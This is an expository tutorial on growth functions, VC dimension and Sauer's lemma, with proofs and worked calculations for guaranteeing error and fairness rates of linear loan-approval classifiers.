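# Growth functions and Sauer's lemma: guaranteeing classifier error and fairness rates for every classifier in a class

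## What has to be guaranteed, and why testing one classifier is not enough

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns one of two labels, 0 or 1, which might mean reject or approve, or genuine or fraudulent. People usually judge a classifier by counting its mistakes on a sample of past cases. This count estimates how often the classifier will err on new cases, but it can be off by chance. Statistical learning theory studies how far off it can be. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded one branch of the field in the 1960s, announced their main result in 1968 and published it in full in 1971. Their result applies to a whole collection of classifiers at once, even an infinite one, provided the collection is not too rich.

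The guarantee has to cover every classifier in the class because people rarely test just one. They usually compare many on a sample and keep the one that does best, which may be good or just lucky. Fairness measurements have the same weakness. If a lender searches for a rule that approves two groups at equal rates, it will probably find one whose rates are nearly equal in the sample, but they may be less equal among next year's applicants.

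### The lender's problem

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past applicants, 1,000 of whom belong to a minority group. Each record contains nine numbers (such as income, existing debts and years at the current address), the applicant's group, and whether the applicant repaid. Assume the lender granted all 10,000 loans, since otherwise it would not know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. It wants a rule for deciding future applications and 95% confidence in whatever it claims about that rule.

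Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, use the standard formal set-up. An applicant is a random triple (X, A, Y), where X is the features, A is the group, and Y is the outcome, here with Y = 1 if the loan is repaid. The sample consists of n independent draws from a fixed but unknown probability distribution P. Treating a human population as a fixed distribution is a strong assumption, as the textbook chapter *Classification* stresses, because populations change.

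The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers the lender will choose from. In this example, it contains every linear classifier on the nine numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and approves if the total exceeds a cut-off. The nine weights and the cut-off are ten adjustable numbers that can each take any real value, so H is infinite. None of these classifiers uses group membership, but they can still treat the groups differently because other features can stand in for it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes this problem as one of redundant encodings.

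Each quantity the lender cares about has a true rate, which is an unobserved probability in the population, and an empirical rate, which is the matching frequency in the sample. Suppose the lender wrote down a linear rule before collecting any of these records. The last column shows how that rule does on the sample. The symbol # means "number of applicants i with", and c_a is the number of sampled people in group a.

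| Rate | True version | Empirical version | Existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, err(h) | P(h(X) ≠ Y) | #{h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} / n | 1,490 / 10,000 = 14.9% |
| Acceptance rate | P(h(X) = 1) | #{h(xᵢ) = 1} / n | 7,670 / 10,000 = 76.7% |
| False positive rate | P(h(X) = 1 given Y = 0) | #{h(xᵢ) = 1, yᵢ = 0} / #{yᵢ = 0} | 630 / 2,100 = 30% |
| Acceptance rate in group a | P(h(X) = 1 given A = a) | #{h(xᵢ) = 1, aᵢ = a} / c_a | majority 7,020 / 9,000 = 78%; minority 650 / 1,000 = 65% |
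| Acceptance rate in group a among repayers | P(h(X) = 1 given A = a, Y = 1) | #{h(xᵢ) = 1, aᵢ = a, yᵢ = 1} / #{aᵢ = a, yᵢ = 1} | majority 6,480 / 7,200 = 90%; minority 560 / 700 = 80% |
| Demographic parity gap | absolute difference between the groups' true acceptance rates | the same with empirical rates | 13 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | absolute difference between the groups' true acceptance rates among repayers | the same with empirical rates | 10 points |

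A false positive here is an approved applicant who defaults. Work on default prediction often labels default as the positive outcome, which reverses these terms and, according to *Classification*, frequently causes confusion.

The two gaps can differ for the same classifier. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity, using loans as an example: people who repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. They object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. In the lender's sample, 80% of the majority and 70% of the minority repaid, so approving exactly those who repaid would give an equal opportunity gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 10 percentage points.

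*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) presents demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The existing rule passes this test, since its measured selection rates of 65% and 78% have a ratio of about 83%. It would fail if the true minority rate were 62%, so a sampling error of three percentage points is enough to change the result.

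Hardt and colleagues deliberately leave out sampling error. They reason that, with two groups and two outcomes, their criteria depend on only a few probabilities for a given predictor, and that a reasonably balanced sample estimates these very accurately. That seems right for a predictor chosen without using the sample, but it is much less clear when the same sample was used to find the predictor.

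### One classifier, fixed in advance

The existing rule is the easy case, because the lender wrote it before drawing the sample. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the rule errs on applicant i and 0 otherwise. The Zᵢ behave like flips of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability err(h), and the empirical error rate is their average. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded how far such an average strays. For n independent variables between 0 and 1, each with mean μ,

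P(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Seldin (2025) gives the proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. For deviations above the mean, the proof uses exp(λ · (sum − nμ)) for some λ > 0. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable reaches t with probability at most its mean divided by t), the probability that the sum exceeds nμ by at least nε is at most the expected value of that exponential divided by exp(λnε). Because the variables are independent, the expected value is a product of n factors, one per applicant. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) because each variable stays within an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for deviations below the mean, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

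This works because the records are independent. If all 10,000 were copies of one applicant's record, the average would be 0 or 1, and collecting more copies would not change it.

Now set the right-hand side equal to δ, the allowed probability of failure, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln 40 is 3.689 and ε is 0.0136. The lender can claim that the existing rule's true error rate is within about 1.4 points of 14.9%, or between 13.5% and 16.3%. The same margin applies to its acceptance rate, but that is a separate claim with its own 5% failure probability. Group rates are estimated from fewer people (1,000, or 700 minority repayers), so they need wider margins.

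The usual normal approximation would give a margin of 0.7 points, about half as wide. Hoeffding's version does not account for a 14.9% error rate varying less from sample to sample than a 50% one, but it holds at every sample size without approximation. Sharper versions exist, though Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, notes that the first improvement came only in 1995.

### A classifier picked because it looked good

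Suppose a lender tests 1,000 worthless rules on ten applicants. Each rule scrambles the application number into a random-looking bit and approves or rejects accordingly, so it is wrong on half of the population. A given rule gets all ten applicants right with probability 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62%. If the lender keeps such a rule and applies Hoeffding's margin for ten applicants, which is 0.43, it will claim that the rule's true error rate is at most 43%, when it is actually 50%.

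More data shrinks the effect without removing it. On 10,000 applicants, the best of the 1,000 worthless rules typically has an empirical error of about 48.4%. The 1.36-point margin should fail at most 5% of the time, but the chance that this rule's empirical error is below its true error by more than the margin is about 97%.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that does not depend on the sample, but the winner is chosen using the sample. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) works through a flawed proof that applies the inequality to a learned classifier as if it were independent of the sample. Seldin explains the problem in terms of exchangeability. If a rule was written beforehand, a new applicant could just as well have been in the sample. This is no longer true of the winner, because swapping a sampled applicant for a new one might have produced a different winner.

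*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the extreme case. Points fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends only on which half a point lies in. A classifier stores the sample, repeats the stored labels for those points, and answers 1 for everything else. It makes no mistakes on the stored sample, however large, but is wrong on half of all new points.

Fresh data would solve this. If the lender sets some applicants aside, chooses a classifier without them and then tests it on them, the classifier counts as fixed in advance with respect to those applicants. Seldin warns that calling something a test set does not keep it fresh. If the lender dislikes the test result, trains another classifier and keeps whichever did better, the test set has become part of the selection. Setting applicants aside also leaves less data for choosing a classifier, and the minority group has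 only 1,000 applicants to begin with.

### The price of a thousand candidates

The union bound offers another way out: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose H has M members and the lender fixes the list before seeing the sample. Give each classifier a failure probability of δ/M. Then the chance that any of the M estimates misses by more than its margin is at most δ, and the margin becomes

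ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

For M = 1,000 this is 0.0230, which comfortably covers the 1.6 points by which the best worthless rule typically beat the truth.

Selecting from more candidates widens the margin only slowly, because the margin depends on M through a logarithm. With a million candidates, the margin is 0.0296, and the lender would need about 10⁸⁵ to raise it to 0.10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the logarithm of the class size as the amount of information needed to specify which member the learner selected.

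Hoeffding's inequality alone guarantees that, for each classifier, the estimate is close with probability 95%, so up to 50 of 1,000 estimates could be off on average. Adding the union bound guarantees that, with probability 95%, the estimates for all classifiers in H are close at once. This guarantee holds however the lender picks a classifier from H and however often it changes its mind. The largest gap between true and empirical rate over all of H is called the uniform deviation. Uniform convergence means that this gap becomes small, with high probability, as the sample grows.

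A finite class can still be too large. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student has an even or odd birthday. There are 2n students, n of them are sampled, and the class contains all 2²ⁿ ways of assigning "even" and "odd" to the IDs. Some classifier in the class fits the sample perfectly, but at least half of the students are outside the sample. Its predictions for them are only guesses, so its expected true error is at least one quarter. The union bound is consistent with this because, with so many classifiers, its margin is above 0.8 at every sample size.

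The plain union bound gives no guarantee for the lender's linear classifiers. There are infinitely many of them, so an equal share of δ is zero, and the sum of infinitely many copies of 2 · exp(−2nε²) is infinite. Unequal shares work for countable classes, whose members can be put in a list. Each classifier h gets a fraction π(h) of δ, and the fractions add up to at most 1. But the linear classifiers are uncountable, and however the lender divides δ, only countably many of them can get a positive share.

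A computer stores each weight in finitely many bits, so it can represent only finitely many linear classifiers. With 32 bits for each of the ten numbers, there are at most 2³²⁰ of them, and the union bound gives a margin of 0.106. This guarantee is valid, but the margin rises to 0.150 if the lender switches to 64-bit numbers, although the available decisions hardly change. The margin therefore reflects the storage format more than the class.

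The waste comes from counting nearly identical classifiers as separate risks. Two linear rules with almost the same weights will usually label all 10,000 applicants identically, so the sample gives both rules the same estimates, and those estimates are off by about the same amount. It is better to count the distinct labelings that H can produce on n points, which is what the growth function does. Turning that count into a guarantee requires a separate proof.

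### What the 95% refers to

Before the lender draws its sample, the existing rule's true error rate is a fixed number and its empirical error rate is random. The 95% is a probability over the draw of the sample. If 100 lenders each drew their own 10,000 applicants from the same population and computed the same kind of interval, on average at most five of the intervals would not contain the rule's true error rate.

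Once the sample has been drawn, nothing random remains. The true error rate either lies between 13.5% and 16.3% or it does not, and the lender cannot tell which. So 95% is not the probability that this particular estimate is right. To get such a probability, the lender would need prior beliefs about error rates, which this theory does not use. Seldin notes that these bounds are usually written with the true rate on the left and an upper limit on the right, which hides the fact that the empirical rate is the random quantity.

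The δ also does not cover violations of the set-up, such as a recession that changes who applies, or records that are not independent because the same household appears five times. Nor does it describe any one applicant.

### The steps of the procedure

1. Fix the hypothesis class, the rates of interest and δ before looking at the sample.
2. Count the distinct labelings that the class can give to n points.
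3. Bound that count with Sauer's lemma, which needs only one number about the class, its VC dimension (10 for linear classifiers on nine features).
4. Turn the bound on the count into a bound on the uniform deviation.
5. Choose a form of the bound and solve it for the margin, or for the sample size that a given margin requires.
6. Redo the calculation for group rates, where the denominators are smaller and themselves depend on the draw.
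7. Apply the result to the classifier actually chosen, and check whether the data meet the assumptions.

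## Counting the labelings a class can produce

Even an infinite class can produce at most 2ⁿ distinct labelings of n applicants, and many classes produce far fewer.

Take n points x₁, …, xₙ. Each classifier h in H turns them into a string of n zeros and ones, (h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)). The set of strings that H produces is the restriction of H to those points. The growth function is the size of the largest restriction to n points:

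Π_H(n) = max over x₁, …, xₙ of #{ (h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)) : h in H }.

Formally this is a supremum over all sets of n points, but some set attains it because the count is a whole number no larger than 2ⁿ. The name comes from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). Other authors call it the shatter coefficient.

### Thresholds and intervals

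Suppose the lender looks only at existing debt and approves anyone whose debt is at most some limit. Take three applicants with different debts, listed from least to most. A limit below all three debts gives 000, and raising it past each applicant in turn gives 100, 110 and 111. The other four strings are impossible, because each would approve someone while rejecting a person with less debt. With n applicants, the limit can fall in n + 1 places relative to their debts, so Π_H(n) = n + 1. The class has one classifier for every real number, but together they can label 20,000 applicants in at most 20,001 ways.

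Now suppose the lender approves applicants whose debts fall between a lower and an upper limit, perhaps because people who have never borrowed have no repayment history. The approved applicants, if any, form an unbroken run in the sorted order. The first and last members determine the run, so there are n(n+1)/2 possible runs, and the lender can also approve nobody. Therefore Π_H(n) = n(n+1)/2 + 1. For three applicants, that is 7 of the 8 strings, all except 101.

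### Why the definition takes a maximum

For thresholds and intervals, any n distinct points give the same number of labelings. For linear classifiers, the number also depends on how the points are arranged. If three applicants, each described by two numbers, form a triangle when plotted, straight lines can produce all eight labelings. Only six are possible if the applicants lie in a row, because no line separates the middle one from the other two.

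The case that arises depends on the sample, and so on the unknown distribution P. The maximum is at least as large as any count the sample could give, and it depends on H alone. Sutherland (2025) points out in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* that taking the maximum removes all dependence on the distribution and leaves a purely combinatorial quantity. The lender can compute it before collecting any records. It also applies unchanged to the minority applicants alone, although their features have a different distribution from the majority's.

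A drawback of taking the maximum is that the worst arrangement of points may be one that P never produces. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also analyzed the number of labelings the class produces on the sample itself. They defined the entropy of the class as the expected base-2 logarithm of this number, and proved that the uniform deviation tends to zero in probability if and only if the entropy divided by n tends to zero. Checking this condition requires knowing P, and the lender doesn't know P.

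### Linear classifiers and Cover's formula

We can treat the cut-off of a linear classifier as one more weight, on an extra feature that always equals 1. The lender's classifiers on nine features then become linear classifiers on N = 10 features that approve an applicant when the weighted sum is above zero. Each one corresponds to a hyperplane through the origin of a ten-dimensional space, with approved applicants on one side.

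Let L(n, N) be the number of labelings that such hyperplanes can produce on n points in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of the points are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a labeling of the first n points that some hyperplane achieves. If one of the hyperplanes achieving it passes through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, and the labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so L(n, N−1) of the labelings extend in two ways. This gives

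L(n+1, N) = L(n, N) + L(n, N−1).

One point can have either label, so L(1, N) = 2, and unrolling the recursion gives

L(n, N) = 2 · [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, N−1) ],

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. Four applicants with two features each (N = 3) have 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labelings out of 16. If the four are the corners of a square, the two missing labelings are those that approve one diagonal pair and reject the other.

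The class cannot produce more labelings of points outside general position, because we can move each point slightly to put them all in general position without losing any existing separation. So L(n, 10) is the growth function of the lender's class.

In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Cover gave a new proof of the formula that now carries his name and listed several earlier ones. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (written in 1966), trace the formula to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli, and its two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826. Schläfli and Steiner were counting the regions into which hyperplanes cut a space. Each applicant cuts the space of possible weights in two, with the weights that approve the applicant on one side and the weights that reject the applicant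 on the other. All weights within one region give the same labeling, so the number of regions equals the number of labelings.

The proof of the guarantee will compare the lender's 10,000 applicants with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so we need L(20,000, 10). It is about 2.8 × 10³³, with a natural logarithm of about 77. The number of all possible labelings, 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, has a logarithm of 13,863. The union bound's margin depends on the logarithm of the count divided by the sample size, which is about 0.008 for L(20,000, 10) and 1.4 for all possible labelings. The number of linear classifiers in 32-bit storage has a logarithm of 222, but the logarithm of L(20,000, 10) does not depend on the storage format.

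In this example, taking the maximum over all possible applicants raises the logarithm only modestly. If one of the nine numbers is always the total of two others, say mortgage debt and other debt, every real applicant lies on one hyperplane. The lender effectively has eight features, and the logarithm of the number of labelings for 20,000 real applicants is at most about 69. The logarithm of the growth function is still 77, because the maximum includes applicants whose debts do not add up.

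Cover also extended the formula to curved boundaries. It applies whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed measurements, such as squares or products of the original features. Adding all squares and pairwise products to nine features gives a rule with 55 weights, counting the constant, and raises the logarithm of the number of labelings of 20,000 points from 77 to about 371.

### Classes that produce every labeling

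Let H contain every classifier that approves a finite list of points and rejects everything else. For any n distinct points, the list can include any subset of them, so Π_H(n) = 2ⁿ. If income and the other features vary continuously, any finite list has probability zero, so every classifier in H has a true acceptance rate of zero. But for any sample, one of these classifiers approves every point in it, so the uniform deviation for acceptance rates is 1 at every sample size.

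If P instead put all its probability on 512 points, the same class could produce at most 2⁵¹² labelings of a sample of any size. The entropy divided by n would then go to zero, and empirical rates would converge to true rates for the whole class at once. The growth function would still be 2ⁿ, because it is a maximum over all sets of n points, including points that P never produces.

A class with a single adjustable number can also produce every labeling. Let the classifier with frequency θ approve x when sin(θx) > 0. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) sets the proof as an exercise and suggests using binary digits. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Multiplying x by 2ᵐ moves the binary point m places to the right, so 2ᵐπx equals π times a whole number whose last binary digit is the m-th digit of x, plus a fraction of π. If the expansion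 ends and some digit after the m-th is 1, the sine is positive when the m-th digit is 0 and negative when it is 1. The classifier with frequency 2ᵐπ therefore labels every such point according to its m-th digit.

To choose n points that can receive every labeling, we list the 2ⁿ labelings in any order and write each point as a binary fraction. The point's m-th binary digit is 0 if the m-th labeling approves it and 1 otherwise, and a final 1 follows these digits. For two points and the order 00, 01, 10, 11, where 1 means approve, the points are 0.11001 and 0.10101 in binary, or 0.78125 and 0.65625. Frequencies of 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π then produce the four labelings in that order. The construction works for any n, so Π_H(n) = 2ⁿ.

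### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of n points if it produces all 2ⁿ labelings of them. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size, as the finite lists and the sine waves do. Any subset of a shattered set is also shattered, so a class that shatters no set of n points shatters no larger set.

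| n | Thresholds | Intervals | Linear, 9 features | All labelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 12 | 67 | 2,046 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 20,000 | 20,001 | 200,010,001 | 2.8 × 10³³ | 4.0 × 10⁶⁰²⁰ |

The VC dimension d of a class is the largest n at which its column matches the last column. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals and 10 for the lender's linear classifiers. With 11 points, the linear classifiers miss only two of the possible labelings, and with 20 points they miss exactly half. If the outcomes of 20 applicants were coin flips, some linear classifier would therefore fit them perfectly half the time. Cover proposed this number of points, two per weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. With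 100 points, the linear classifiers produce only about three in every 10¹⁸ possible labelings. Sauer's lemma, covered in the next section, bounds a class's count at every n using only n and d.

To prove that a class has VC dimension d, one must find a single set of d points that the class shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1 points. Failing to shatter one particular set therefore does not limit the VC dimension. Linear classifiers on two features cannot shatter three applicants whose feature values lie on a line, but their VC dimension is still at least 3 because they can shatter three applicants whose feature values form a triangle. Sine-wave classifiers cannot label the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 1, 0, 1 at any frequency, yet their VC dimension is infinite.

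Sutherland gives ten points that the lender's class shatters. One has all nine features equal to 0, and each of the other nine has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The weight on its nonzero feature decides the label of each of these nine points, and a constant too small to change those labels decides the label of the all-zero point.

For the other half, take any eleven applicants and add to each the constant feature 1. Eleven vectors with ten coordinates are linearly dependent, so there are numbers α₁, …, α₁₁, not all zero, for which the sum of αᵢ times vector i is the zero vector. In the constant coordinate, this gives α₁ + … + α₁₁ = 0, so some of the αᵢ are positive and some negative. Suppose a linear classifier approves exactly the applicants with positive αᵢ. Their scores are above zero and everyone else's are zero or below, so the sum of αᵢ times score i is positive.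 But the score is linear, so that sum is also the score of the zero vector, which is 0. This contradiction shows that no linear classifier produces this labeling.

### Parameters are a poor guide

The VC dimension of a class often equals its number of adjustable parameters, but not always. The lender's class has ten weights and VC dimension 10, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David compute that rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, which need four numbers, have VC dimension 4. But multiplying all ten of the lender's weights by the same positive constant changes no decision, so the class has only nine degrees of freedom. If the lender adds a tenth feature that is the sum of two existing ones, the classifier has eleven weights and the VC dimension is still 10. The sine waves have one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

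The sine example depends on unlimited precision. To shatter ten points, the digit construction needs points with 1,025 binary digits each. Shattering requires a different classifier for each labeling, so a class with M members can shatter at most log₂ M points. Sine waves with a 64-bit frequency therefore have a VC dimension of at most 64. The same bound gives 320 for the lender's classifiers in 32-bit storage, far above the true value of 10. The gap can be arbitrarily large. For thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to k, the bound grows with k while the VC dimension stays at 1.

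### From labels to errors, groups and pairs

The lender wants guarantees about error rates, but the counts so far are of decisions. Fix the sampled applicants and their outcomes. A classifier's error pattern is the string with a 1 wherever its label differs from the outcome. Flipping the labeling's entries for everyone who repaid gives the error pattern. Flipping a fixed set of positions never makes two different strings equal, so there are as many error patterns as labelings. For example, suppose the first and third of the three applicants sorted by debt repaid. The labelings 000, 100, 110 and 111 become the error patterns 101, 001, 011 and 010. The number of patterns is the same for every set of outcomes, so the growth function for errors is also Π_H(n), and its logarithm for the lender is still 77.

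For patterns such as "approved and in the minority group" or "approved and later defaulted", the lender sets entries to 0 instead of flipping them. The first pattern sets the entries of everyone outside the minority group to 0, and the second does the same for everyone who repaid. This can make two labelings identical but cannot increase the number of distinct labelings, so there are at most Π_H(n) patterns of each kind, and fairness rates will not need a new count.

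When two classifiers vary at once, h over a class H and g over a class G, their joint behavior on n points consists of one labeling from each, so there are at most Π_H(n) · Π_G(n) joint behaviors. The same limit applies to any pattern computed from the pair, such as "both approve" or "the two disagree". Multiplying counts adds their logarithms, so a second class usually loosens the guarantees only mildly.

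Suppose the lender uses one linear classifier for the majority and another for the minority. For 20,000 applicants, the logarithm of the number of labelings is at most 77 + 77 = 154, and the true figure is lower because each classifier labels only its own group. Setting separate cut-offs on one fixed score would give a much smaller logarithm. If the lender instead uses a single linear classifier but wants to check its acceptance rate for every possible age band, the age bands add 19 to the logarithm, because they are intervals and can produce 200,010,001 labelings. The total is then at most 77 + 19 = 96.

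The product can be larger than the actual number of labelings. An interval is the overlap of a lower limit and an upper limit, and lower limits and upper limits each form a class with n + 1 labelings of n applicants. For three applicants, the product is 4 × 4 = 16, but the direct count gave 7.

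## Sauer's lemma, its proof and its use

Cover's formula depends on the geometry of hyperplanes, and few other classes have an exact count. But working out a class's VC dimension is often feasible, and Sauer's lemma turns that single number into a bound on the count for every n. If H has VC dimension d, then

Π_H(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

The right-hand side is the number of ways to pick at most d points out of n. If n ≤ d, this includes every subset, so the sum is 2ⁿ. If n > d, the sum is less than 2ⁿ, though only slightly at first. For d = 10, the sum is 2,047 when n = 11 and 2ⁿ is 2,048, but it is 1.9 × 10¹³ when n = 100 and 2ⁿ is 1.3 × 10³⁰.

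Sauer's lemma assumes only a bound on the VC dimension. If that dimension is 10, then for every set of 11 points the class fails to produce at least one of the 2,048 possible labelings, and the missing labeling may differ from set to set. This is enough to rule out all but about 15 in every 10¹⁸ labelings of 100 points.

### The proof

Karlin (2017) derives the lemma in *Lecture 3* from a stronger statement that does not involve VC dimension: any finite, non-empty set of labelings of some points shatters at least as many subsets of those points as it has members.

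The empty subset counts too. It has only one labeling, the empty one, so every non-empty L shatters it.

Take any n points, and let L be the set of labelings that H gives them. L shatters at least |L| subsets of these points, and each has at most d points, because H shatters no larger set. There are C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) subsets with at most d points, so |L| is at most that number. This bound holds for every choice of n points, so it also holds for the maximum of |L| over all choices.

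The proof of the stronger statement is by induction on the size of L. A single labeling shatters the empty subset, so the statement holds when L has one labeling. Now suppose L has at least two labelings and the statement holds for all smaller sets of labelings.

1. Pick a point x on which two of the labelings disagree. Let L₀ contain the labelings that give x the label 0, and L₁ those that give it 1. Neither is empty, so both are smaller than L.
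2. By the induction hypothesis, L₀ shatters at least |L₀| subsets and L₁ at least |L₁|. None of these subsets contains x, because x has the same label throughout L₀ and throughout L₁.
3. L shatters every subset that L₀ or L₁ shatters. If both of them shatter the same subset T, then L also shatters T with x added, since L₀ supplies every labeling of T with x labeled 0 and L₁ supplies every labeling of T with x labeled 1.
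4. So a subset that only one half shatters counts once for L, and a subset T that both halves shatter counts twice, as T and as T with x. L therefore shatters at least |L₀| + |L₁| = |L| subsets.

The labelings in L must disagree on x. Karlin's notes fix an arbitrary point, but if all the labelings agree on it, one half is empty and the other is L itself, so the induction makes no progress.

### Five labelings of three points

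Karlin illustrates the statement with the labelings 011, 110, 101, 100 and 111 of the points x₁, x₂ and x₃. Splitting on x₁ gives L₀ = {011} and L₁ = {110, 101, 100, 111}. The single labeling in L₀ shatters only the empty subset. On x₂ and x₃, the labelings in L₁ are 10, 01, 00 and 11, all four possibilities, so L₁ shatters the empty subset, {x₂}, {x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. Both halves shatter the empty subset, so adding x₁ to it gives another subset, {x₁}, that the full set of labelings shatters. That makes five shattered subsets for five labelings.

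Splitting on x₂ instead gives groups of two and three labelings and the same five shattered subsets. No other subset is shattered, because the pairs {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} never receive the label 00, and shattering all three points takes eight labelings.

Here the two numbers are equal, but L can shatter more subsets than it has members. For example, the two labelings 00 and 11 shatter three subsets, the empty one and each single point.

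Füredi and Pach (1992), in *Traces of Finite Sets*, present a different proof, which Peter Frankl and Noga Alon found independently. The proof changes a chosen point's label from 1 to 0 in every labeling where it is 1, unless the result is already in the set. The number of labelings stays the same, and the set shatters no subset that it did not shatter before. This is because if the set produced only one of two patterns on a subset that differ only at the chosen point, it still produces only one of them after the change.

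We repeat this step with each point until nothing changes. In the example, treating x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn leaves 011, 010, 001, 000 and 100. Changing any 1 to a 0 in one of these labelings gives another labeling in the set. So if a labeling in the set approves exactly the points in T, the set also contains a labeling that approves exactly the points in each subset of T, which means it shatters T. The original set must then have shattered T as well. The five remaining labelings approve {x₂, x₃}, {x₂}, {x₃}, nobody and {x₁}, which are the five subsets found above.

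### When the bound is exact, and what it rules out

The lemma's bound is the smallest possible in terms of n and d alone. Let H contain every classifier that approves at most d points. H shatters any d points but cannot approve d + 1 points at once, so its VC dimension is d. On n points, it produces exactly the labelings that approve at most d of them, and the number of these labelings is the sum in the lemma. The class of all classifiers that reject at most d points also attains the bound, and Füredi and Pach describe many less obvious examples.

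The debt rules from the last section also attain the bound. For thresholds, d = 1 and the sum is n + 1. For intervals, d = 2 and the sum is 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 = n(n+1)/2 + 1. The lender's linear classifiers fall short of the bound by C(n−1, 10), which is 1 at n = 11 and 92,378 at n = 20.

A class's growth function can also be far below the bound. For example, a class that produces all 2ᵈ labelings of d particular points and rejects everything else has VC dimension d, but its growth function never exceeds 2ᵈ.

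Vapnik and Chervonenkis drew the main consequence of the lemma, that a growth function either equals 2ⁿ for every n or is at most a polynomial in n. It equals 2ⁿ when the VC dimension d is infinite, and when d is finite the lemma bounds it by a polynomial of degree d. No class can therefore have a growth function of 1.5ⁿ or 2^√n. To prove polynomial growth, it is enough to find one n at which the growth function is less than 2ⁿ, because d is then smaller than that n.

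If the count grows polynomially with the sample size n, its logarithm divided by n goes to zero as n grows, and so does the union bound's margin, whereas for a count of 2ⁿ the ratio stays at ln 2 and the margin does not vanish.

### The simplified form

The sum is awkward in algebra, so most texts replace it with a single power. For n ≥ d ≥ 1,

C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ,

where e is 2.718…. The tutorial *Sauer's Lemma* derives this from the binomial theorem. Multiply the i-th term by (n/d)ᵈ⁻ⁱ, which is at least 1 because n/d ≥ 1 and i ≤ d. Take out the common factor (n/d)ᵈ, which leaves the sum of C(n, i) · (d/n)ⁱ. Extending this sum from i = d up to i = n can only increase it, and the extended sum is (1 + d/n)ⁿ by the binomial theorem. Since 1 + t ≤ eᵗ for every t, this is at most eᵈ, and (n/d)ᵈ · eᵈ is the bound.

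For the lender's class, with d = 10, the counts compare as follows:

| n | Cover's exact count | Sauer's sum | (en/d)ᵈ | All labelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,047 | 57,131 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 616,666 | 22,555,101 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10³³ | 2.8 × 10³⁶ | 2.3 × 10³⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁶⁰²⁰ |
| 20,000 (natural logarithm) | 77 | 84 | 86 | 13,863 |

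At 20,000 points, Sauer's sum is about 1,000 times the true count, and the simplified form is another 8 times larger. These factors add about 7 and 2 to the logarithm, raising it from 77 to 86. Margins grow with the square root of the logarithm, so they widen by less than 6%. For linear classifiers, a lender who knows only the VC dimension therefore gets almost the same margin as one who knows the exact count.

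For small n, the simplified form is weaker than the trivial bound 2ⁿ. With d = 10 and n = 20, it allows 22.6 million labelings when only 1,048,576 exist. It first drops below 2ⁿ at n = 31 for d = 10, and at about n = 3.05d for larger d. Sauer's sum never exceeds 2ⁿ, and a computer evaluates it instantly, so there is little reason to put numbers into the simplified form.

Another closed form avoids the problem. Flip n coins, each of which lands heads with probability p = d/n, where p is at most 1/2. Any particular outcome with at most d heads has a probability of at least pᵈ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ. All such outcomes together have a probability of at most 1, so their number, which is Sauer's sum, is at most

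(n/d)ᵈ · (n/(n−d))ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

This bound never exceeds 2ⁿ, and it equals 2²⁰ at n = 20 and d = 10. At n = 20,000 and d = 10, its logarithm is 86, the same as the simplified form's.

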